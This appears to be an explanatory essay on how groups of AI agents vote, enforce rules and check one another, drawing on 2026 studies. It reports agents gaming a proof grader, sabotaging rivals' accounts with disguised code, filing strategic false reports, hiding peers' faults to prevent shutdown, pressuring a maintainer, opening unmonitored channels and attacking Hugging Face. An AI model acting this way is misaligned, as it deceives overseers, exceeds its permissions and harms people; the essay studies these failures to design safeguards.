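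Even in a secret ballot, agents may not report what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who thinks the defendant is guilty but reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight are split evenly. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, so she votes to acquit. If everyone reasoned this way, the jury would acquit a defendant all nine believed guilty. Language models may rarely reason so strategically, but it would be safer to ask each agent for its own judgement than to ask it to help the group reach the right verdict.

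### Groups that discuss before they vote

Agents in real teams usually talk before they decide, and discussion could let the strong agent explain what the others have missed. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) tested this in teams of four. Each agent first gave its own answer, then all four discussed the problem for four rounds and decided by majority vote. No agent had a special role. Some of the teams combined models of very different ability, whereas many studies of group discussion use copies of one model.

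One set of experiments gave teams of agents three exercises from research on human teams. In two, the team ranked fifteen items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In the third, it ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers made one agent an expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. They measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position.

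| Exercise | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert was | Team told who the expert was | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Pappu and colleagues split the shortfall into a failure to identify the expert and a failure to use its knowledge. In the two survival exercises, naming the expert made almost no difference, so nearly all of the shortfall came from failing to use what it knew. In the student election, naming the expert removed much of the shortfall. A team of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself did not cause the shortfall.

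In the transcripts, the agents seem to have treated the expert's ranking as one opinion among several. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to rank a heating unit higher because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but then proposed a position in between. In the Moon and election exercises, teams fell further behind their expert the more often the other agents proposed compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and the more often the expert gave way (0.58 and 0.61). Teams did better when the other agents deferred to the expert. The lost-at-sea results showed the same pattern but were not statistically significant. These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors, and compromising is easier on a ranking than on a yes-or-no vote.

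Larger teams fell further behind the expert, and the correlation between team size and the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across teams of two, four and eight agents. By Condorcet's theorem, extra voters should narrow the gap if they are better than chance and err independently. The added agents were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, both small and now old models, and they probably shared the same misconceptions.

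The other experiments used five sets of 100 questions and teams of four models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. In these experiments, the "expert" for each question was whichever agent had answered it correctly, or the team's best model overall if none had.

| Questions | Vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | At least one agent right |
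|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

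Pappu and colleagues' results are less damning than their headline claim that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when they know who it is. That range compares teams that did not know who the expert was with a hypothetical "best member" that always picks the right agent to follow. Those teams were only one or two points behind the best single model on three of the five question sets and half a point behind on a fourth, which is well within the noise for 100 questions. The gap was large only in mathematics. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five sets.

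However, naming the expert on these questions nearly gave teams the answer, since a team could have reached the score in the last column by copying the named agent. Teams still fell 4% to 24% short of that score, so they failed to use some of the expert's knowledge. No real group has such a guide to who is right on each question, so the results without one better indicate what to expect.

Discussion improved on a plain vote, and it doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam. The four models on that team scored 29%, 15%, 14% and 12.5% individually, so an equal vote lost most of the strongest model's correct answers. Discussion recovered most of them, but the team still did no better than the strongest model alone.

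### Compromise as protection

The same habit of compromise may protect a team against a saboteur. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking for the two survival exercises and told it to make the team do badly. The results barely worsened at any team size. They argue that discussion diluted the saboteur's proposals just as it had the expert's.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment had only three runs per condition and did not involve an expert. The other agents had no reason to think the saboteur knew more than they did. The experiment did not test the harder case of a strong agent that turns against a group after earning its trust.

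They also used an automatic method to search for instructions that would make teams follow the named expert more closely. On the Moon exercise, the best instructions reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone, by telling agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. A team that followed these instructions faithfully would also copy a saboteur's ranking if one were named as the expert. This is the same choice as between equal and optimal weights, except that the prompt sets the weights.

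Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable. They did not compare these models with versions that lacked this training, so this remains a guess.

### When every member holds part of the answer

Weighting votes assumes that some agents judge better than others, but sometimes no agent can judge well alone because the decisive evidence is spread across the group. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts that every agent knows favour the wrong choice, and the right one becomes clear only when the agents combine what each knows separately.

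In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed and then voted on two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models, also over 400 episodes each. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from failing to share the facts or act on them. Most of the groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the facts all the agents had in common led them to the wrong option.

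All four agents in a group were the same model, so the test measured unequal information, not unequal ability. In the repository, one weak agent might notice that the strong agent deleted a test, another that it changed a tax table, and a third that it asked for access to the payment system. Each fact looks harmless next to a clear description and a passing test suite, so all three weak agents wrongly vote to approve, and no weighting of their votes can change the result.

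Telling agents who knows what seems to help. Pappu and colleagues' student election was also a hidden profile. In one version, each of the four agents held the private information about one candidate. The team's error was 66% higher than that of a single agent with all the information. When the researchers told the team which agent knew about which candidate, the excess shrank to 17%, too small to distinguish from zero with 30 runs. The same instructions made little difference in the Moon exercise, where the excess stayed at about 110%. A group could also require every agent to list the facts it has observed before anyone proposes a verdict, so that agents share private evidence before a consensus forms.

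### Estimating the weights

The optimal weights depend on each agent's accuracy, which nobody knows exactly. It can be estimated from the agent's track record on decisions whose right answer later became clear, but a short record can mislead. The strong agent, which is right 95% of the time, has a 36% chance of getting twenty decisions in a row right (0.95²⁰). An estimate based only on that record would put its accuracy at 100% and its weight at infinity, so its vote alone would decide every outcome.

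A small error in the weight can change whose vote decides the outcome. In the group of five, a simple majority is the best rule if the strong agent's accuracy is below 84.5%. Between 84.5% and 96.7%, the four weak agents should overrule the strong agent only when they are unanimous, and above 96.7% the group should always follow the strong agent. Reliably distinguishing an accuracy of 95% from one of 97% would take several hundred checked decisions.

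Ability also varies with the task. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o trailed Opus 4 by more than 22 points on graduate science questions but was about level with it on short factual ones. A group could keep a separate record for each kind of work, such as tax calculations, tests and documentation, but each record would then rest on fewer decisions. Even with a good record for each task, a fixed weight cannot identify the questions on which a weaker model is right and the strongest is wrong, and there are often such questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model answered 29% of the questions correctly, while at least one of the four models was right on 47.5%.

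Shapley and Grofman suggest that when voters have no track record, they can rate one another's competence, and an iterative procedure can combine the ratings. This works for people who can recognise expertise they lack. Weak agents that cannot follow the tax code may instead rate how confident or polished the strong agent sounds.

A group can also estimate accuracy from how often its members agree. If the agents err independently, the strong agent agrees with each weak one on 68% of yes-or-no questions (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3), and two weak agents agree with each other on 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). For any two agents i and j,

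2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

For two equally accurate weak agents, the left side is 0.16, so 2p − 1 is 0.4 and p is 70%. For a strong and a weak agent it is 0.36, which makes 2p − 1 for the strong agent 0.36/0.4, or 0.9, and its accuracy 95%. The agreement rates alone have revealed who is strong, without a single known answer. (As in peer prediction, reversing every answer would leave the agreement rates unchanged, so somebody has to assume that most of the group does better than guessing.)

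Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested a more general version of this with nine small language models and 1,560 questions. Their algorithm uses its current estimates of the models' reliability to calculate how likely each proposed answer is to be right. It then updates each model's reliability based on the probabilities of that model's answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The weighted group answered 76.9% of the questions correctly, two points more than the best single model. The lead narrowed to 1.6 points when that model was allowed to answer the mathematics questions eight times. The algorithm's weights, estimated from agreement between the models without an answer key, did about as well as weights fitted to known answers.

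The method assumes that each model has one fixed reliability and that the models err independently, so copies that share mistakes can look more reliable than they are. It could also rate the only competent agent as unreliable. The same problem affects a simple rule that Anthropic used as a baseline in its test with the lying scout. The rule ignored a scout once its reports had contradicted two others. This works when the others are honest and well informed, but in the repository it would ignore the strong agent as soon as two weak agents made the same mistake.

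### Trust that an agent can spend

Once the group could check the results, it could soon neutralize an agent that always voted wrongly. Rozza and colleagues' rule gives a negative weight to any model that does worse than guessing, so its votes count as evidence for the opposite answer. A competent saboteur would therefore vote honestly nearly all the time. If the strong agent deliberately gave the wrong answer to one question in a hundred, its agreement with each weak agent would fall from 68.0% to 67.6%. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take tens of thousands of questions.

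If the agent lied only once, about the change that mattered most, its earlier record would contain no sign of the lie. A track record shows how good an agent's judgement is and how it behaved when it had little to gain by lying, but it is much weaker evidence about a decision where the agent has a lot to gain. The weights in the five-agent example are optimal on average over all the changes, but the group would have a 24% chance of being right on the change the agent lied about.

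One response is to vary the weights with the stakes. The repository could use accuracy weights for routine fixes, where the extra five points add up and somebody can undo a mistake. For changes that move money or widen an agent's permissions, it could return to equal votes or require every agent's approval, so that an agent could not gain extra power over large decisions by behaving well on small ones. Hiding occasional decisions with known answers among the real ones would make lying riskier for an agent, provided it could not tell them apart.

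People also behave well to protect their reputations, but Anthropic notes that agents currently have no reputation to lose. Operators can copy or repurpose an agent, so one with a bad record can return as a new copy with no record. After an update to the underlying model, the new version may also inherit voting weight that the old version earned. A group that relies on reputation would need to know which model and version cast each vote, and to start a new record when either changes.

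Not knowing how much weight each agent's vote deserves is a reason to give them equal votes. The philosopher David Estlund argues against rule by the most competent partly because nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could fairly object. Fairness to the voters matters less when they are agents working for a principal, but the principal may still doubt which agent is most competent, and also whether that agent is honest.

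## Agents that report and punish one another

A vote can keep a bad change out of the program, but the agent that proposed it loses nothing and can try again. Under peer enforcement, agents report each other for breaking the group's rules, and the group penalizes violators, for example by taking away credit, access or reputation.

A breach leads to a sanction only if somebody notices it, proves it and reports it to someone who can impose the sanction and does. Suppose the strong agent in the payroll repository deletes a test that its tax module keeps failing. A weak agent notices because the repository records every deletion. It proves the breach by restoring the test and running it, a check that any other agent can repeat. It then tells the group, which bars the strong agent from merging changes for a day.

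If each of these steps succeeds 90% of the time, the breach leads to a sanction 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the strong agent instead hides a fault in code the others can barely follow, and they notice only 30% of such faults and can prove only half of those, the chance of a sanction falls to 12% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9). A sanction deters a calculating agent only if the penalty exceeds the gain from the breach divided by this chance. The penalty must therefore exceed about one and a half times the gain for the deleted test, and more than eight times the gain for the hidden fault. A penalty as harsh as the second does a lot of damage when the charge is false.

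Agents may also respond to penalties differently from self-interested people. Kolt (2026), who applies the law and economics of agency to AI, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

### A rule without a penalty

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. It describes a group of agents that noticed, proved and reported cheating but had no way to penalize it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had meant to study collaboration.

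The researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The problems ranged from simple to unsolved. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof the grader accepted. The researchers told the agents that any attempt to bypass verification would earn zero credit.

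The group solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. Then one agent found that the automatic grader would accept some submissions that did not prove the intended statement. Over the next 27 minutes, agents claimed the other 34 problems by cheating.

Nine agents, which the researchers call exploiters, dismissed the rule and used the exploit. Five more, called converts, refused at first but later gave in. Another 24 were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and raised the alarm, although nobody had told them to police their peers. The remaining 62 never noticed the exploit. Whistleblowers made up 63% of the 38 agents that knew about it.

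One agent that switched to cheating saw that peers were getting fraudulent proofs accepted and concluded that the threat of zero credit "now appears to be a bluff". The system also locked each problem permanently to the first agent to submit, so an honest agent could lose a problem while still working on it. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that some agents switched to cheating after repeatedly losing problems this way.

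The whistleblowers tried almost every option they had. An agent called prover-beta audited the library, warned three peers, filed formal complaints and stopped proving theorems in protest. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and then quit. Others demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes.

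None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run. Agents couldn't dispute a claim, remove a fraudulent proof from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Credit was permanent, so an agent kept its reward even if its fraud was proven. The boycott probably helped the cheaters, since it left them with fewer competitors.

Agents that looked in the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs and copied the method, but prover-beta could detect the fraud only because the proofs were public. Closing the library would have slowed the spread of the exploit but also prevented the audit. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026) quotes the researchers as also arguing that agents without legitimate channels set up unmonitored ones. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's agents did this before they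 attacked the software platform Hugging Face. A less drastic change than closing the library would have been to suspend credit for any proof as soon as an agent posted a reproducible demonstration that it was fraudulent.

A better grader would have stopped this exploit. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes the grader as a lightweight check of the code that does not fully check its meaning. The researchers argue, however, that patching becomes a continual contest in which the exploiters have the advantage of speed and persistence, an argument that concerns flaws nobody has found yet.

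All 100 agents ran on the same model, so the study is evidence about agents with equal capabilities. Cheating and whistleblowing recurred in independent runs, but the shares of agents in each group come from a single run. One whistleblower guessed that the problems were a test of its alignment, and some of the others may also have behaved better because they suspected that someone was watching.

### Penalties without a rule

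Agents in one of Anthropic's experiments had the opposite problem, since they had plenty of power to punish each other but no agreed rules for using it. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite one Python program in a different language. They worked on separate machines but had to install their results on a shared fourth machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

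Each agent was legitimately following its user's instructions, but the agents soon mistook interference with their work for deliberate sabotage and retaliated without establishing whether anyone had broken a rule. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

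Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed to stop. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 were settled by force or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In successful episodes, agents explained their conflicting orders, removed their hostile code, sometimes apologised, and asked for a person to intervene.

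The 98% figure makes the truces look more reassuring than they are. In some episodes, a Mythos agent locked out its rivals and only later restored their access and negotiated. When one agent has already won, a truce depends on that agent's willingness to give up control. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

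Agents could also shape the terms of a contest in their own favour. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. The agents followed a rule they had made together, but one of them had designed it to win, and the users had no say in it.

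### Ostrom's principles

The DeepMind researchers compare their library to a commons, a resource that many people share and any of them can damage. Elinor Ostrom studied fishers, farmers and herders who had managed such resources for generations, often without an outside authority enforcing the rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight features that the lasting arrangements had in common. The researchers take up two of them, graduated sanctions and collective rule-making.

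Under graduated sanctions, a first or minor offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones. A small penalty allows for mistakes, keeps a useful member in the group, and shows the others that somebody is watching. Ostrom argued that people are willing to follow a burdensome rule as long as they see that most others follow it too. DeepMind's converts stopped believing that most others were following the rules once fraudulent proofs entered the library without consequence. A brief suspension for the first cheater might have changed their minds with little disruption.

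Collective rule-making lets most of the people affected by a rule help change it, because they are usually the first to learn where it goes wrong. DeepMind's whistleblowers correctly diagnosed the faulty grader but could not change it or the rule that locked credit to the first claimant.

Two of Ostrom's other principles bear on these experiments. Members need monitors who answer to them, and they need a quick, easy way to settle disputes. Anthropic's agents could have used a dispute procedure to find out that their orders conflicted before they started disabling accounts. Monitoring takes the least effort when it is a by-product of ordinary work. Where farmers take turns drawing water, the next in line waits nearby and sees at once if the current user runs over time. An agent whose own code depends on the tax module has a similar reason to test it.

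The remaining four principles are clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that suit local conditions, outside authorities that recognise the group's right to organise, and several layers of organisation in large systems.

The people in Ostrom's communities often knew each other for decades and could not replace themselves with new copies, as AI agents might. A farmer can see that a neighbour is taking too much water without being a better farmer, whereas detecting a breach in the tax code takes nearly as much skill as writing it. Agents may also write poor rules, as the simulations by Niranjani and colleagues suggested, so collective rule-making has less support than graduated sanctions as a remedy for groups of agents.

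### Reporting as a weapon

Giving agents the power to punish creates a new way to cheat. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three competitive settings in which agents could report each other for breaking the rules:

- In the marketing setting, agents wrote advertisements and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users, under rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies.
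- In the chatbot setting, pairs of agents answered the same request and five simulated users chose the better answer. OpenAI's policies supplied the rules.
- In the fishing setting, agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish that would recover from light fishing but collapse from overfishing. The rules came from a United Nations code of conduct.

The first two settings had 16 to 64 agents, and the lake setting had 4 to 20. Simulations lasted up to 15 rounds, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

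Half the agents were good and half were bad, and all ran on Qwen3-Next-80B. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents by training the model on bad advice and insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. For comparison, they trained the good agents on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they used prompts to create the bad agents. The mildest instruction was to win at all costs, and the most explicit was to get rid of competitors by reporting them.

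At first, any report immediately removed the accused agent. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, although neither their training nor their instructions mentioned this tactic. One reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

On the lake, the same agents mostly told the truth. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those who overfish. This contrast suggests that the marketing agents' false reports were strategic. Agents prompted to win at all costs did not adapt this way. They made false reports on the lake too, which eliminated most of the group within three rounds.

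Further tests support the result. Agents built on GPT-OSS-120B behaved similarly, and doubling the harmful training examples from 10,000 to 20,000 produced more false reports. Adding competitors made no clear difference. Some bad agents also abused others outside the reporting system, by threatening rivals or asking other agents to report a third.

### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to handle reports more carefully. In the simplest, a model checked the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, together with the reporter's reason, before any agent was removed. To save compute, they used Qwen3-0.6B, which is far smaller than the agents.

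Even when reports are checked, an agent can accuse the same rival repeatedly. If the checker wrongly upholds 10% of false reports, a bad agent that accuses one rival in each of 15 rounds has a 79% chance of removing it (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The second scheme therefore removed any agent whose report failed the check. This deters false reports, but it removes agents for honest mistakes as well as for lies.

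The other two schemes give each agent a reputation, which determines how much its reports count. If v of its past reports passed the check and f failed, then

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the checker steps in once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent's report is therefore enough by itself, but an agent that has lost reputation needs support from others or has to report repeatedly.

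This formula is easy to exploit, because an agent can balance every false report with two valid ones and keep its reputation at 2/3 or above. Out of 300 reports, 100 could be false. The last scheme, EscRepVote, makes each false report cost more than the one before:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

One false report now lowers a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, and it takes six valid reports to recover. After two false reports, recovery takes 18. To keep its reputation at 2/3, an agent can make only nine false reports out of 300. The bad agent that accuses the same rival for 15 rounds now triggers at most four checks, which reduces its chance of success from 79% to 34%.

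To compare the schemes, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of rule-abiding agents removed, then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would produce. A score of 1 equals chance, and higher is better. The table gives average scores over eight runs for agents trained to be bad and for those given the most explicit prompt.

| Response to a report | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, prompted | Chatbots, prompted | Fishing, prompted |
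|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove reporters who fail it | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing failed reporters works best against agents that openly abuse the system, since most of them soon expose themselves, but it does worse than chance in the chatbot setting with trained agents. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, and took less checking than the simple check in eight of them. Escalating penalties would probably work best for an organisation that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

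Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt replaced the penalty factor of 3 in the formula with 5 and then 7, the score in one chatbot test rose from 3.13 to 6.61 and then fell to 3.64, which they attribute to chance. They measured rule-breaking with another language model, which agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations.

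EscRepVote escalates the penalty for false reports, but the penalty for breaking a rule is still permanent removal. Ye and Steinhardt leave temporary suspensions and limits on activity to future work, so their experiments do not test graduated sanctions in Ostrom's sense.

### Agents that stay silent

All of these schemes depend on honest agents choosing to report, which they may not think to do. In Ye and Steinhardt's chatbot pilots, agents concentrated on writing good answers and overlooked obvious violations, so the final instructions reminded every agent to consider whether to report its last opponent. Groups without such a reminder might report much less. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring agents to review a randomly chosen peer from time to time, or giving a small bonus for accurate reports.

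An agent may also keep quiet to protect a peer. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that they found an AI manager might inflate another agent's performance review if a bad one could lead to a shutdown. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes the lead author, Dawn Song, who warned that oversight breaks down if monitors protect their peers. Critics told Axios that the results may reflect the experiment's design more than any tendency of the models to cooperate. If the tendency is real, permanent removal is a poor default penalty, because an otherwise honest agent may hide an offence that it would report if the penalty were a day's suspension.

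Reporters may also fear retaliation. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic (2026) describes a real case involving matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. Unlike reviewers, whose identities are usually public, reporters can remain anonymous. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents saw who had been removed but not who had reported them. Anonymity protects honest reporters but makes it harder for an innocent agent to show that its accuser is a rival.

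### When the strong agent is the accused, or the accuser

None of these enforcement experiments put strong and weak agents in the same group. DeepMind used one model throughout, Anthropic used copies of one model in each episode, and Ye and Steinhardt's good and bad agents shared a base model. The only capability gap was between the agents and the small model that checked their reports. The weak judge therefore had modest success in checking stronger agents, but many of the violations, such as invented product claims and fake endorsements, were easier to recognise than a subtle fault in three thousand lines of code.

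Weak agents will probably miss more breaches, just as the less capable models handled the lying scout worse in Anthropic's test. Practice may partly help. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue from simulations of learning agents that skill at enforcing one rule transfers readily to others. A weak agent could learn how to file a report and apply a sanction by practising on trivial offences, but it would still need to understand the tax code to recognise a breach of it.

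Weak agents may also fail to prove what they notice, and a reputation system then penalizes them as if they had lied. Suppose an honest weak agent is wrong in one report out of ten. Under EscRepVote, its reputation is back at its starting value of 0.67 after 20 reports and falls to 0.36 after 100. A strong agent that is wrong once in 100 reports has a reputation of 0.96, and a deliberate false charge would lower it only to 0.91. Ye and Steinhardt prove that any agent with a steady share of false reports eventually loses all influence. This stops a dishonest agent from building credibility with valid reports, but in an unequal group it could also strip honest weak agents of their influence and leave the strong one as the most credible accuser.

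One remedy is to judge reports by evidence that others can check, whoever files them. If a weak agent submits a test that the tax module fails, the group can run the test and ignore the agent's reputation. A weak agent with only a suspicion could request a review without making an accusation, and it would face no penalty for a failed request unless it made too many.

False charges by the strong agent are harder to guard against. It could accuse a weak reviewer of approving dangerous code and give a technical explanation that neither the accused nor the checker can follow. Ye and Steinhardt's checker reads the accuser's reason but no reply from the accused, much like a judge with a single adviser. The debate experiments suggest that adding a second strong agent to argue the other side could help. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target the checker directly,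 but they did not test this.

A group may not punish a strong agent it depends on, even when the charge is proven. Removing the only agent that understands the tax module could do more harm than the offence, and the strong agent may know that. A graduated sanction is more practical here because the group can revoke the agent's right to merge changes but still let it write code for others to approve.

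The group must also be able to enforce the sanction. Anthropic's agents locked each other out with ordinary administrator powers, and a much stronger agent would presumably win such a contest against weaker ones. It would be safer if the software hosting the repository carried out suspensions, using permissions that none of the agents can change.

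## Copies, conformity and collusion among the checkers

Votes, peer scores and reports are worth less when the agents behind them are not independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Agents may also go along with others, or collude against the people who rely on them to check one another. Nearly all the evidence comes from groups of identical or similar agents, so applying it to unequal groups takes some extrapolation.

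### How much another copy adds

Suppose n reviewers in the payroll repository each score how risky a change is, and the group takes the average. Each reviewer's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The error of the average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent reviewers, with r at zero, would bring this down to σ²/n. The correlated group is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent reviewers:

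effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 2 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth fewer than two independent ones, and so are a hundred.

The formula is exact for averaged scores, but with yes-or-no votes, accuracy also depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose weak agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If they all give the same answer as each other on half of the changes and judge the other half independently, the majority vote of a very large group is right 85% of the time. Now suppose that 63% of changes are easy, so that each agent judges 95% of them correctly, and the other 37% contain a trap that each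 agent has only a 28% chance of avoiding. Individual accuracy and correlation are unchanged, but the majority falls into nearly every trap and is right only 63% of the time, which is worse than any single agent.

Requiring a second approval is less risky, because an extra reviewer with a veto can only increase the number of faults caught. If two agents each miss 30% of faults, they both miss 9% when their misses are independent and 19.5% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

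Reid and colleagues call this problem monoculture collapse. It is hard to notice because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out, a shared failure looks exactly like corroboration. The article suggests treating unanimous agreement on a novel or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign.

### How alike different models are

Using models from different companies should lower the correlation, but perhaps not by much. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with K options and err independently, they should agree with probability

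expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (K − 1)

The second term covers cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. Similarity is then

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its chosen answer. It is also a different quantity from r, so 0.42 can't go straight into the formula for the effective number.)

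Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged.

A larger study of over 350 language models supports this finding. According to Gradient Institute, it found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

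Some of this likeness may come from the tests. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would match more than a third of the time. The best models also get few questions wrong, and in some of those cases they may agree because they are right and the answer key is wrong. Still, an organisation cannot assume that two strong models from different companies are independent reviewers. It would need to measure how often both miss the same fault in its own kind of work.

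### Acting alike without copying

Anthropic has several examples of agents behaving alike. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model all started at once, and 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned one another about.

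Anthropic calls these failures of conformity, but the agents with the matching branch names had probably not copied anyone. They started from the same model with much the same context and made the same choice. Identical choices can do damage even when agents don't influence each other. In a test with a shared job queue, agents with no other way to coordinate all decided to submit requests at very high frequency. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

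Conformity and shared mistakes need different remedies. Keeping reviewers apart until they have reported stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't prevent mistakes they would have made anyway. Using different models helps with shared mistakes, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from giving in to the majority.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, and unintentionally gave many of them tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another on internal infrastructure. They then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

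Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the logs. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get credit for tasks they could not solve.

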